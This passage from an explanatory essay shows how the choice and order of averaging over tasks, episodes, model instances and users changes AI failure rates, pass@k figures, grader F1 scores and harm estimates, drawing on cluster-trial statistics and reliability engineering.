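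Real grids are rarely square. With 5 instances and 12 tasks, an evaluator needs one function to combine 12 numbers and another to combine 5. Kiss and Okamura show that if a family of reflexive, strictly increasing functions gives the same result in either order on grids of every shape, then every function in the family is a weighted quasi-arithmetic mean with the same f.

None of these theorems covers a mean in one direction and a maximum in the other, because each assumes one function, or one family of functions, in both directions. Two different functions give the same result in either order if they *commute*. *Self-Commuting Lattice Polynomial Functions* (Couceiro and Lehtonen, 2009) defines this in the same way as bisymmetry, but with one function for the rows and another for the columns. Two functions can each be bisymmetric and still fail to commute, as the arithmetic and geometric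 means do in the invented grid. The arithmetic means over tasks are 30% and 60%, and their geometric mean is 42.4%. The geometric means over instances are 20% and 63.2%, and their arithmetic mean is 41.6%.

### Means and maxima

The gap is much larger when one step is a maximum. Suppose that A always fails task 1 and never fails task 2, while B does the opposite:

| Failure rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean over tasks |
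|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Instance B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Maximum over instances | 100% | 100% | |

If the evaluator averages over tasks first, the worst instance has a failure rate of 50%. If the evaluator first takes the maximum over instances for each task, the mean of the maxima is 100%, because every task has an instance that always fails it.

The 50% figure applies to a customer who receives one copy, possibly the worst, and uses it for every task. The 100% figure applies if each task goes to the copy that handles it worst, as when an attacker can choose the copy. Neither figure measures how often both copies fail the same task, which never happens in this example.

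The maximum of the means can never exceed the mean of the maxima, because each instance's rate on a task is at most the maximum for that task. The two figures are equal only if one instance has the highest failure rate, or ties for it, on every task. In the original complete grid, B fails more often than A on both tasks, so both orders give 60%.

The gap is also limited. On any task, the highest failure rate among the instances is at most the sum of all their rates. The mean of these maxima over tasks is therefore at most the sum of the instances' mean rates, which is at most the number of instances times the mean rate of the worst one. With two instances, taking the maximum on each task before averaging can at most double the figure. If ten instances each always fail a different one of ten tasks and no others, the figure rises from 10% to 100%.

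Some of the gap may be chance. Suppose two copies of a model each have a 10% chance of failing any task, and each attempts the same 1,000 tasks once. The copy that happens to fail more often will have an observed failure rate slightly above 10%. But if the copies' outcomes are independent, at least one copy fails a given task with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Taking the maximum on each task before averaging counts a failure by either copy, so the mean of the maxima will be about 19%.

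Minkowski's inequality extends the result from maxima to power means. If one step uses a power mean with exponent p and the other uses a larger exponent q, applying q last never gives a larger result than the reverse order, provided the rates are positive. The rule about means and maxima is the case where p = 1 and q grows without limit. With p still 1 and q finite, each task is a vector of failure rates with one entry per instance. The power mean of the entries is the vector's length, up to a constant factor, and the length of an average of vectors never exceeds the average of their lengths.

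The table below applies this to the two instances that fail opposite tasks. The step over tasks is always an arithmetic mean, while the exponent of the step over instances varies:

| Exponent for the step over instances | Tasks first | Instances first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (quadratic mean) | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% |
| Maximum | 50% | 100% |

An evaluator might choose a quadratic mean to give bad instances extra weight without ignoring the others. With this mean, the two orders of averaging still give results 21 points apart.

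### Medians

Evaluators sometimes report a median so that one extreme instance or task doesn't dominate the result. On a two-by-two grid this makes no difference, because the usual median of two numbers is their mean. With three instances and three tasks, the median of medians can depend heavily on the order:

| Failure rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Median over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | 60% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
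| Instance B | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Instance C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median over instances | 5% | 60% | 5% | |

Taking the median over tasks first gives 60%, 60% and 5%, whose median is 60%. Taking it over instances first gives 5%, 60% and 5%, whose median is 5%. The arithmetic mean of the nine cells is 29.4% in either order.

The gap between the two orders has no fixed direction, unlike the gap between means and maxima. If we swap the roles of instances and tasks in the table, the tasks-first result becomes 5% and the instances-first result becomes 60%. An evaluator therefore can't tell which order is more cautious without looking at the data.

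The pattern of high and low cells comes from an array of zeros and ones that Couceiro and Lehtonen use in proving which functions built from maxima, minima and constants are bisymmetric. The maximum and the minimum are bisymmetric, but the median of three numbers, which is the largest of the three pairwise minima, is not.

### At least one failure in several attempts

The maximum also appears with only one model instance. If we score a failed episode as 1 and a successful one as 0, the maximum of ten scores is 1 when at least one of the ten episodes fails. The probability of at least one failure depends on whether the episodes come from one task or several.

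Suppose an agent never fails task 1 and fails task 2 in 20% of episodes, independently each time. If a user picks one of the two tasks at random and repeats it ten times, the chance of at least one failure is 0 for task 1 and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% for task 2, which averages to 45%. If the user instead picks a task at random for every episode, each episode fails with probability 10%, and the chance of at least one failure in ten episodes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

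| Number of episodes | One task, repeated | A fresh task each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 50 | 50% | 99.5% |

Both columns have the same expected number of failures, one in ten episodes. But when the user repeats one task, all the failures fall in half of the cases. The first column therefore never exceeds 50%, while the second approaches 100%. A schedule of exactly five episodes on each task gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, which differs from both columns because the schedule prevents the harmless task from coming up unusually often.

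The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as the failure rate p rises. For any curve of this shape, the average of its values at several rates is at most its value at the average rate, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Pooling the tasks before applying the formula can therefore raise the estimated chance of at least one failure but never lower it. The overstatement is small if the tasks have similar failure rates and zero if the rates are equal.

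Evaluations of AI agents use two measures of this kind, both usually stated in terms of success. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a task's failure rate is p, pass@k is 1 − pᵏ and pass^k is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus pass^k. Pass@k suits settings where retrying is easy and wrong answers are easy to spot. It also suits attacks on a model's safeguards, if "success" means the attacker gets through, because attackers can often try again.

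Milletarì and Kundu advise calculating pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging over tasks, and warn that applying the formula to a pooled success rate generally gives a different quantity. For the two tasks above, the agent's pass^10 values are 100% and 10.7%, which average 55%. The pooled success rate of 90% gives 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. Pooling therefore understates pass^k and, by the same reasoning, overstates pass@k.

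The evaluator also has to estimate each task's pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 16 successes in 20 attempts, the standard estimate of pass^10 is 8,008 / 184,756, or 4.3%. Raising the observed success rate to the tenth power instead gives 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this simpler method overestimates pass^k on average because it amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. The standard estimate is unbiased, although it can still be far from the true value for any one task.

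The choice of k can affect a comparison between models as much as the choice of weights. Milletarì and Kundu compare a Qwen model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks from the Thinkingbox benchmark. The trained version has a higher single-attempt success rate in all five business areas, with gains ranging from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 points in banking support. On pass@5, the overall difference is no longer statistically significant, and on pass@20 the two versions are almost indistinguishable. We would expect this pattern if the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

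### Episodes until the first failure

If every episode fails independently with probability p, the expected number of episodes up to and including the first failure is 1/p. Developers may prefer this figure for rare failures, because "one failure in 10,000 episodes" is easier to picture than 0.01%. But when failure rates differ, calculating 1/p for each rate and then averaging gives a different result from averaging the rates first and then calculating 1/p.

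Suppose one task fails once in 100 episodes and another once in 10,000. Their mean failure rate is (0.01 + 0.0001) / 2 = 0.00505, or about one failure every 198 episodes. The mean of their waiting times is (100 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,050 episodes. The figure of 198 episodes is the *harmonic mean* of the waiting times, and the harmonic mean of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean.

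Both figures describe a real waiting time. If every episode uses a freshly drawn task, the first failure comes after 198 episodes on average. If we choose one task at random and repeat it until it fails, the average is 5,050. Half of these repeated runs still fail within the first 339 episodes, because half of the time we choose the less reliable task. The mean is much higher only because the other task can run for so long before it fails.

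If 10,000 episodes are split equally between the two tasks, the expected number of failures is 50 from the first task and 0.5 from the second. A reader who took the larger figure to mean one failure per 5,050 episodes would expect only about two in total. The mean waiting time also becomes infinite if one task never produces a failure, however often the other tasks do.

Research papers don't always make the order of averaging clear, but Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) do in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study of rare failures in simulated agents that drive a car or keep a humanoid body standing. One plot shows the expected number of episodes until failure for agents chosen by two testing methods. According to the caption, the solid lines correspond to the averaged failure probability, so Uesato and colleagues averaged the failure rates over five random seeds before converting the result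 to an expected number of episodes.

Their other results show how much the order could matter. They trained five driving agents and calculated how many episodes random testing would need, on average, to find a failure in each. The least reliable agent needed 200, the median one 1,000 and the most reliable 2,700. For these three agents alone, averaging the failure rates first gives about 470 episodes, while averaging the waiting times gives 1,300. The humanoid agents needed 60,000, 110,000 and 180,000. These figures are proportionally closer together, so the two methods differ less, giving about 96,000 and 117,000.

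### Two formulas for macro F1

The order of averaging also affects the scores of the automatic graders that detect failures. An evaluation with thousands of episodes usually relies on such a grader to label each one as a failure or as safe, and someone has to check those labels against human judgement. For the failure label, *precision* is the share of the grader's flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real failures that it flagged. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

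Each label has its own precision and recall, and *macro F1* summarises them with equal weight per label, or class. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas for it in the literature. Let Pᵢ and Rᵢ be the precision and recall for class i, and let P̄ and R̄ be their means over the n classes:

- averaged F1: the mean over classes of 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)
- F1 of averages: 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

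The first formula takes the harmonic mean within each class and then the arithmetic mean over classes. The second reverses the two steps. The arithmetic mean is a power mean with exponent 1 and the harmonic mean is one with exponent −1, so the rule for power means implies that averaged F1 is never the higher of the two scores. Opitz and Burst prove this and show that the scores agree only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes n is even, and to 0.5 − 1/(2n²) when n is odd.

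One of their numerical examples comes close to the limit, and we can read it as a test of a failure detector. Out of 10,200 episodes, 100 are failures and 10,100 are safe. The detector flags all 100 failures, but it also flags 10,000 of the safe episodes:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1% | 100% | 0.02 |
| Safe | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Mean over classes | 50.5% | 50.5% | |

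Averaged F1 is 0.02, while the F1 of the averages is 0.505. The detector labels only 200 episodes correctly, and a failure rate calculated from its labels would be 99% instead of the true 1%. If its 10,000 errors were split evenly between false alarms and missed failures, both formulas would give 0.02.

The choice of formula can also change which classifier ranks first. In an example from Opitz and Burst, as a classifier becomes more biased towards one class, the F1 of the averages rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while averaged F1 falls from 0.49 to 0.48. Whether a team tuning its grader would keep this change depends on which score it uses.

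The order of averaging matters especially for failure detectors because failures are usually rare. If 5% of episodes are failures and a grader labels episodes by tossing a coin, its precision is about 5% for failures and 95% for safe episodes, and its recall is 50% for both. Averaging precision and recall across the two classes before computing F1 gives 0.50, while computing F1 for each class and then averaging gives 0.37. In a simulation with this 95-to-5 split and 1,000 random datasets, Opitz and Burst found a typical gap of 0.13 between the two scores and a correlation of only 0.72.

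The gap is much smaller for better classifiers on less skewed data. In Opitz and Burst's other simulations, it reached about 2 percentage points when the classes were mildly unequal in size, and 0.8 to 1.7 points when they were equal. Gaps of this size can still reverse a close comparison. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, because researchers usually choose a macro score to give rare classes equal weight, and ask authors to at least state which formula they used.

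## Which question does each weighting answer?

A weighting amounts to a way of drawing a case at random, and it suits a decision if the draw resembles how people will encounter the system. A company forecasting how many messages its mailbox agent will leak next month needs the chance of failure in a random episode of that month's work. A customer who will receive one copy of the agent needs the chance of failure for a random copy.

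| Random draw | A decision it serves | A decision it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | How many staff to hire to deal with failures, if the episodes come from real use | Whether to permit a dangerous task that makes up little of the log |
| Task | Which of two systems is more reliable across a benchmark | How many incidents to expect when users request some tasks far more than others |
| Task family | Whether a safety fix works in different kinds of scenario | Whether to buy an agent for work that falls almost entirely in one family |
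| Model instance | Whether to adopt a training recipe when a single training run will supply the product | How much harm a fleet will do when a few copies do most of the work |
| User | How many customers will need support | How many messages human reviewers will have to read |
| Hour of operation | How many engineers to keep on call | Whether to replace a slow agent with a fast one |

Task families matter when an evaluator has written many versions of one scenario. Suppose an agent fails 60% of the time on each of twelve versions of the mailbox scenario and never fails on three other scenarios, each from its own family. Its average failure rate is 48% with equal weight per task and 15% with equal weight per family. Equal weight per family stops the twelve near-copies from dominating the result, but a company that uses the agent only for mail should expect a failure rate of 60%.

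Failures per hour depend on speed as well as reliability. An agent that completes ten tasks an hour and fails 1% of them causes 0.1 failures an hour, while one that completes two tasks an hour and fails 3% of them causes 0.06. The on-call engineer will be called out more often for the faster agent, even though it fails a third as many times over the same number of tasks.

A failure rate per user can mean the average of users' failure rates or the share of users who met at least one failure. If one user meets 1 failure in 10 requests and another meets 1 in 1,000, the average is about 5%, but the share is 100%.

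### Participant-average and cluster-average effects

Statisticians have studied the choice between such averages most closely in *cluster-randomised trials*, experiments that assign a treatment to whole groups of people, such as hospitals or schools. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, define two averages of the treatment's effect. Let βⱼ be the effect in cluster j, meaning the mean outcome its participants would have with the treatment minus the mean they would have without it. If cluster j has nⱼ participants, and the trial has M clusters and N participants in all, the two averages are

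- participant-average effect: (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼβⱼ
- cluster-average effect: (1/M) Σⱼ βⱼ

The participant-average effect weights every person equally, which suits a health service that wants to know how many patients a treatment would save. The cluster-average effect weights every hospital equally. Kahan and colleagues suggest it for questions about the hospitals themselves, such as how well they carried out the new procedure.

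Lee, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Saturation in G*, treat the participant-average and the cluster-average as members of one family, in which each cluster gets a weight λ. Setting λ to the cluster's size gives the participant-average, and setting it to 1 gives the cluster-average. The family covers the mean outcome under a single treatment as well as treatment effects. If the clusters are tasks, the participants are episodes and the outcome is failure, the two averages of that mean outcome are the episode-weighted and task-weighted failure rates. One of their simulations has four equally common kinds of cluster, with average sizes of 20, 60, 100 and 120 and treatment effects of 0.5, 1, 5 and 3, respectively. The participant-average effect is 3.1 and the cluster-average effect is 2.375.

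The two averages differ here because larger clusters tend to have larger treatment effects. Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*. The term also covers cases where the outcomes themselves depend on cluster size, for example because large hospitals take sicker patients. The covariance formula given earlier measures how far either kind of dependence moves an average.

The distinction between the two forms matters when an evaluator compares two AI systems. Suppose system X fails 10% of episodes on an easy task and 50% on a hard one, and system Y fails 20% and 60%. With equal weights, the averages are 30% for X and 40% for Y. If the easy task has three quarters of the weight, they are 20% and 30%. The gap is 10 points either way because it is 10 points on each task, but the ratio of Y's odds of failure to X's rises from 1.56 to 1.71. Kahan and colleagues explain that a difference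 in proportions depends on the weighting only if the effect varies with cluster size, whereas an odds ratio typically depends on it even if only the outcomes vary with cluster size.

One reanalysis used data from a trial of a sedation protocol for 2,449 critically ill children in 31 clusters of 12 to 272 children. The outcome was noisy breathing after doctors removed the breathing tube. With equal weight per child, the odds of noisy breathing were 1.65 times as high under the protocol as under usual care (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.67). With equal weight per cluster, the ratio was 1.38 (0.87 to 2.19), which is not statistically significant. Calculating log-odds within each cluster before averaging, again with equal weight per child, gave a ratio of 1.83, so the order of steps also mattered.

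The protocol's apparent effect was larger in the seven clusters with at least 100 children (an odds ratio of 2.26) than in the other 24 (1.15). But chance could explain that difference (p = 0.21), so the trial doesn't establish that cluster size was informative. Lee and colleagues also found no clear evidence of informative cluster size in a trial of a pain programme, in which 105 primary-care providers each had 2 to 12 patients. The programme lowered pain by 0.63 points on a 40-point scale when patients were weighted equally, and by 0.70 points when providers were.

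Researchers don't agree on a default weighting. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, recommend analysing clusters as the primary approach. Su and Ding (2021), in *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments*, answer an older criticism that this analysis fails to estimate the average effect on individuals. They argue that it treats the clusters as the population and so estimates a different quantity, which is useful in its own right. Kahan and colleagues say the choice should depend on the trial's objectives.

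Some standard software estimates a third average. A *mixed-effects model*, a common choice for clustered data, allows each cluster its own baseline. In its simplest linear form, it gives a cluster of n participants a weight proportional to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. The result is the participant-average when ρ is 0 and the cluster-average when ρ is 1. In the invented table, task 1 has 90 episodes with a 10% failure rate, and task 2 has 30 episodes with a 70% failure rate. With ρ = 0.05, task 1 gets about 57% of the weight, and the average is about 36%, between the episode-weighted 25% and the task-weighted 40%. Because the model estimates ρ from the data, the weights can change when the evaluator grades the same episodes for a different kind of failure.

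### Episode counts that the evaluator chooses

Evaluators usually choose how many episodes to run on each test task, whereas the number of patients in a hospital is a fact about the hospital. Running a task another fifty times would not make it more important in the world. A test's episode-weighted rate is therefore calculated like a participant-average, but it may not describe an actual population of participants.

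Bugni and colleagues identify two designs that avoid the problem in their school example, where pooling results from only some of the pupils gave neither average. The pooled result equals the cluster-average if researchers sample the same number of people from every cluster, and the participant-average if they sample the same fraction of every cluster. By the same reasoning, pooled test episodes give the failure rate for real use if the number of episodes for each task is proportional to how often users request it.

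This problem is common even where the theory is well known. Bugni and colleagues surveyed the cluster-randomised experiments that *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published from 2018 to 2022. Most papers didn't explicitly discuss which average the analysis was meant to estimate, and in as many as a third of the experiments, the analysis did not necessarily recover either average.

Their theory also assumes that the choice of whom to sample doesn't depend on the outcomes, except through known characteristics of the cluster such as its size. Evaluators break this assumption when they repeat a task because the agent just failed it. Suppose an agent fails each of many tasks half of the time, and the evaluator runs each task once, then once more if the agent fails. Half of the tasks end with an observed failure rate of 0%, a quarter with 50% and a quarter with 100%, so the task-weighted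 rate is 37.5%. The episode-weighted rate is still 50%, because every four tasks produce on average three failures in six episodes. If the tasks had different failure rates, though, the extra episodes would go mostly to the tasks the agent fails often, and episode weighting would give those tasks too much weight.

An evaluator can run two AI systems on the same task from the same starting state and directly observe the difference between them on each task. This is an advantage over trials, where a hospital normally receives either the treatment or the usual care, so researchers never see how the same patients would have fared under the other option.

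### Weighting by real use

Athey and Imbens describe a way to carry the results of an experiment to a new setting, which is to reweight its participants to match the people in that setting. For an AI system, the equivalent is to weight each type of task by its share of real use:

failure rate in use = Σₖ pₖrₖ,

where pₖ is the share of requests that are of type k and rₖ is the failure rate on that type. If 60% of requests are for task 1 and 40% for task 2, instance A in the invented table will fail 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26% of them, compared with 14% in the test log. Instance B never attempted task 1, so its rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%.

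Software engineers have long used such shares to plan tests and measure reliability. They call the list of shares an *operational profile*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits the idea to a 1993 paper by John Musa. Musa (1999) defines the profile as the complete set of a system's functions and the probability that each occurs. In his example of a telephone system, answered voice calls to a customer without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%.

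Work on machine learning now uses the same idea. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) measures a classifier's reliability by the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, because they use it differently.

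*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example of how much the mix of tasks can change a failure rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user would see a failure rate of about 13% if 90% of their questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, and about 41% if those proportions were reversed. These mixes are illustrative, because nobody had measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

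The formula is correct only under three conditions, one of which is that the evaluator knows the shares. Usage logs can be too small to show rare types of request, and privacy rules may limit what developers can record. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore estimates a range for the shares, which narrows as the log grows, and includes this uncertainty in the final reliability claim. Instance A's failure rate rises by 0.4 points for each percentage point of use that moves from task 1 to task 2. If the evaluator knows only that task 2 makes up between 30% and 50% of requests, the failure rate lies between 22% and 30%.

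The task types must also be narrow enough that the test cases within each type are as hard, on average, as the real ones. Suppose an agent leaks a confidential message in 5% of episodes when the request is friendly and in 45% when it is manipulative. A test with equal numbers of both gives a rate of 25% for "requests for confidential messages". If nine out of ten real requests are friendly, the true rate is 9%, and knowing how common such requests are overall won't correct the error. *More Agents, More Reliable?* divides requests by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available to the model. But narrower types each contain fewer episodes, and more of them contain none.

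Finally, the system has to behave in the test as it does in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the error rates in its tests don't represent ordinary traffic, because OpenAI selected conversations likely to provoke bad responses. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader scored an updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 0.05% gives 4.5 bad responses per 100,000 messages, which is probably too high, since most real conversations on the subject should be easier than the test cases.

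The size of an improvement can also differ between a test and real use. In the tests on severe mental health symptoms, the share of non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8% with the update, a drop of 89%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. For self-harm and suicide, the drop was 61% in the tests and an estimated 65% in real traffic. OpenAI may have measured compliance differently in the two settings, so the choice of conversations may not explain the whole gap.

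Past shares of requests don't predict future shares when someone attacks deliberately. An attacker who discovers that instance A fails at task 2 half of the time will request only task 2, and will succeed in half of the attempts however rarely ordinary users request it.

### Rates per message, per user and per hour

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of exposure, which need not be the number of episodes. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989) gives failures per thousand hours of program execution as a common measure. Evaluators of AI agents can also count harmful actions per run, which came to 0.16 in AISI's halted exercise.

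When copies of an agent differ in exposure, such as hours of use, evaluators must choose between a *ratio of totals* and a *mean of ratios*. Suppose one copy fails twice in 1,000 hours and another fails three times in 10 hours. The ratio of totals is 5 failures in 1,010 hours, or about 5 per thousand hours. The copies' separate rates are 2 and 300 per thousand hours, so the mean of ratios is 151 per thousand hours. Like a micro average, the ratio of totals weights each copy by its exposure. It suits a company that expects the copies to keep dividing the work as before. The mean of ratios suits a customer who will receive one of the copies at random and run it full time. In this example, though, it depends mostly on three failures in 10 hours.

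OpenAI's post gives separate estimates per user and per message for three kinds of sensitive conversation:

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures measure how often the situations arise. They are not failure rates, because ChatGPT may respond well. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. Under the narrower definition, the share of messages would be at most 0.05% and probably lower.

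The share of users is higher in every row because a user can show signs in a few messages and send many others that show none. For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. If users who show these signs send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs, or one in fourteen if they send twice as many. Rounding makes these estimates rough, since a reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

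A service that wants to offer help to people in crisis needs the share of users, while a team that reviews flagged messages needs the share of messages. If a million weekly users each sent 100 messages a week, the psychosis figures would mean 700 people and 10,000 messages.

Rates per user also depend on the length of the period. If the same million people use ChatGPT every week for a year, the share who show signs of psychosis or mania at least once could be as low as 0.07%, if the same people show signs each week, or as high as 3.6%, if different people do each week. The share of messages with such signs would be 0.01% in both cases.

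Detection errors can also affect the two rates differently. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a user counts as soon as one message is flagged. This adds only 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages flagged. But among users who send 100 messages a week, it wrongly flags about 0.1% of them, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. OpenAI notes in another post that signals of risk can be spread across messages, so a detector that reads each message alone could miss them.

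### Weighting by severity

Usage shares describe how often each type of task occurs. *Severity weights* describe how much harm a failure does. If a failure on task type k causes harm sₖ, the expected harm per request is

Σₖ pₖrₖsₖ.

Expected harm is measured in units such as dollars and can be larger than one. Suppose one agent books 5% of meetings on the wrong day, at a cost of $10 each time, and another leaks a contract in 1% of requests, at a cost of $1,000 each time. The second agent has the lower failure rate, but its expected cost per request is $10, compared with $0.50 for the first.

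An evaluator may rescale the severity weights so the result looks like a percentage. With the 60-to-40 mix above, instance A fails 26% of requests. If a failure on task 2 does ten times as much harm as one on task 1, the expected harm is 0.6 × 10% × 1 + 0.4 × 50% × 10 = 2.06 units per request. If instance A failed every request, the expected harm would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 units per request. Dividing 2.06 by 4.6 gives 45%, which is the share of the possible harm that occurs. Calling it a failure rate would suggest that instance A fails nearly half of its requests.

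Musa's approach keeps the failure rates separate and sets a stricter limit for worse failures. Lecture slides from RIT, the Rochester Institute of Technology, reproduce his targets:

| Impact of one failure | Target, failures per hour | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths, or more than $1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| One or two deaths, or about $1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
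| $1,000 | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| $100 | 10⁻² | 100 hours |
| $10 | 10⁻¹ | 10 hours |
| $1 | 1 | 1 hour |

Multiplying each target by the cost beside it gives about $1 of expected loss per hour in every row. The table therefore uses the same trade-off between frequency and severity as an expected-harm calculation, but a system has to meet each target separately, so it can't offset frequent leaks by making fewer scheduling mistakes.

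## What counts as a model instance, and does each one count equally?

An instance-weighted failure rate depends on whether the evaluator counts training runs, configurations or running copies as instances. Depending on that choice, equal weighting gives the same weight to each run, each configuration or each copy.

### Training runs, configurations and copies

A *training run* begins with a random seed, which settles details such as the model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Runs with different seeds follow the same recipe but produce different models. If a developer picks the seeds at random and weights each run equally, the average failure rate estimates how often a model from this recipe will fail. A customer who buys a finished model needs that model's failure rate, and the other runs matter much less. Equal weighting is also misleading if the developer trains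 ten models and releases only the one that did best in testing, because customers will never use the other nine.

A *configuration* is a model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. Evaluators rarely draw configurations at random, so an equal-weight average depends on which ones they included. A forecast should weight each configuration by its share of real use.

The same problem arises when researchers vary the training data on purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes versions of the open model Qwen that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 medical questions. The share of harmful answers in the training data takes eleven values from 0% to 100%, five of which are 75% or higher. An equal-weight average over these models would therefore mostly reflect which shares the researchers chose.

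*Copies* share the same weights and configuration. If they carry nothing over between episodes, a thousand copies that attempt a task once produce the same kind of data as one copy that attempts it a thousand times. Either way, the results are a large sample of only one system's behaviour. Copies will still appear to differ by chance. Suppose 100 copies each attempt a task ten times, with a 10% chance of failure each time. About 35 of them will never fail, and about 7 will fail at least three times.

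In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguish variation within one model from variation between retrained copies when they measure how consistent a model's errors are. Textbooks usually describe retraining the model with new seeds, but Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and collect at least 30 answers to most questions.

Copies of a model are different instances in a stronger sense if they keep memories of past work or receive different instructions from customers. An evaluator then has reason to compare their failure rates.

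### The same average from different failures

Suppose ten instances have an average failure rate of 10%. They might each fail 10% of episodes, or one might always fail and the other nine never fail:

| | Every instance fails 10% of episodes | One instance in ten always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Expected failures in 20 episodes on one random instance | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one failure in those 20 episodes | 88% | 10% |
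| Chance that the second episode fails, if the first did | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of at least one failure if each of 20 episodes goes to a freshly chosen instance | 88% | 88% |

The 88% is 1 − 0.9²⁰, the same calculation as for repeated attempts at a task. The last row shows that a user whose requests go to a random instance each time can't tell the two cases apart by checking whether anything went wrong, although a user who keeps one instance can.

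Suppose ten customers each receive one instance and run 20 episodes. If every instance fails in 10% of episodes, about nine customers will see a failure, and most of those will see between one and three. If one instance always fails and the other nine never do, one customer will see 20 failures and the others none. A company that can test every instance before shipping should prefer the second case, since one episode per instance is enough to find the bad one. If the company can't test them, and 20 failures would ruin a customer who could tolerate two, it should prefer the first.

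These cases have the same average failure rate, but the variance of the instances' failure rates is 0 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

Hägele and colleagues use a similar measure for questions instead of instances. They divide a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance), and call the inconsistent share *error-incoherence*. For a pass-or-fail question with failure probability p, the mean squared error is p, of which p² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.9 for a model that fails each of ten questions 10% of the time, and 0 for a model that always fails one question and never fails the rest. In their tests of science questions, coding and safety, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Retrying a task helps more when errors are inconsistent, because a consistent error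 will recur in every copy of the model.

### How much separately trained models differ

Training runs that use the same recipe can produce both working and broken models. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models that help control simulated robots. Over ten random seeds, half of the runs collapsed, meaning that the model represented different inputs in almost the same way. None collapsed after a change to the training method. An average over the original runs would describe neither the working models nor the broken ones. But a developer can detect this kind of collapse before release and discard the broken models, so they would have no weight in a forecast for customers.

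Language models' safety scores can also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tuned models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the seed. It measured harmfulness with SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the Dolly dataset scored 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. If these were the lowest and highest of the five scores, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.04, because the range of five values from a bell curve averages 2.3 standard deviations.

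That is probably an upper estimate for the effect of the training seed, because it comes from the most variable combination and randomness in the models' replies adds to the differences between them. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the base model's level in every case, so the seed affected the size of the increase but not the conclusion that fine-tuning weakened safety.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate variation in cognitive biases among models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three different random seeds. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied slightly less. A training recipe's general-knowledge scores may therefore look more stable than the behaviour of the models it produces.

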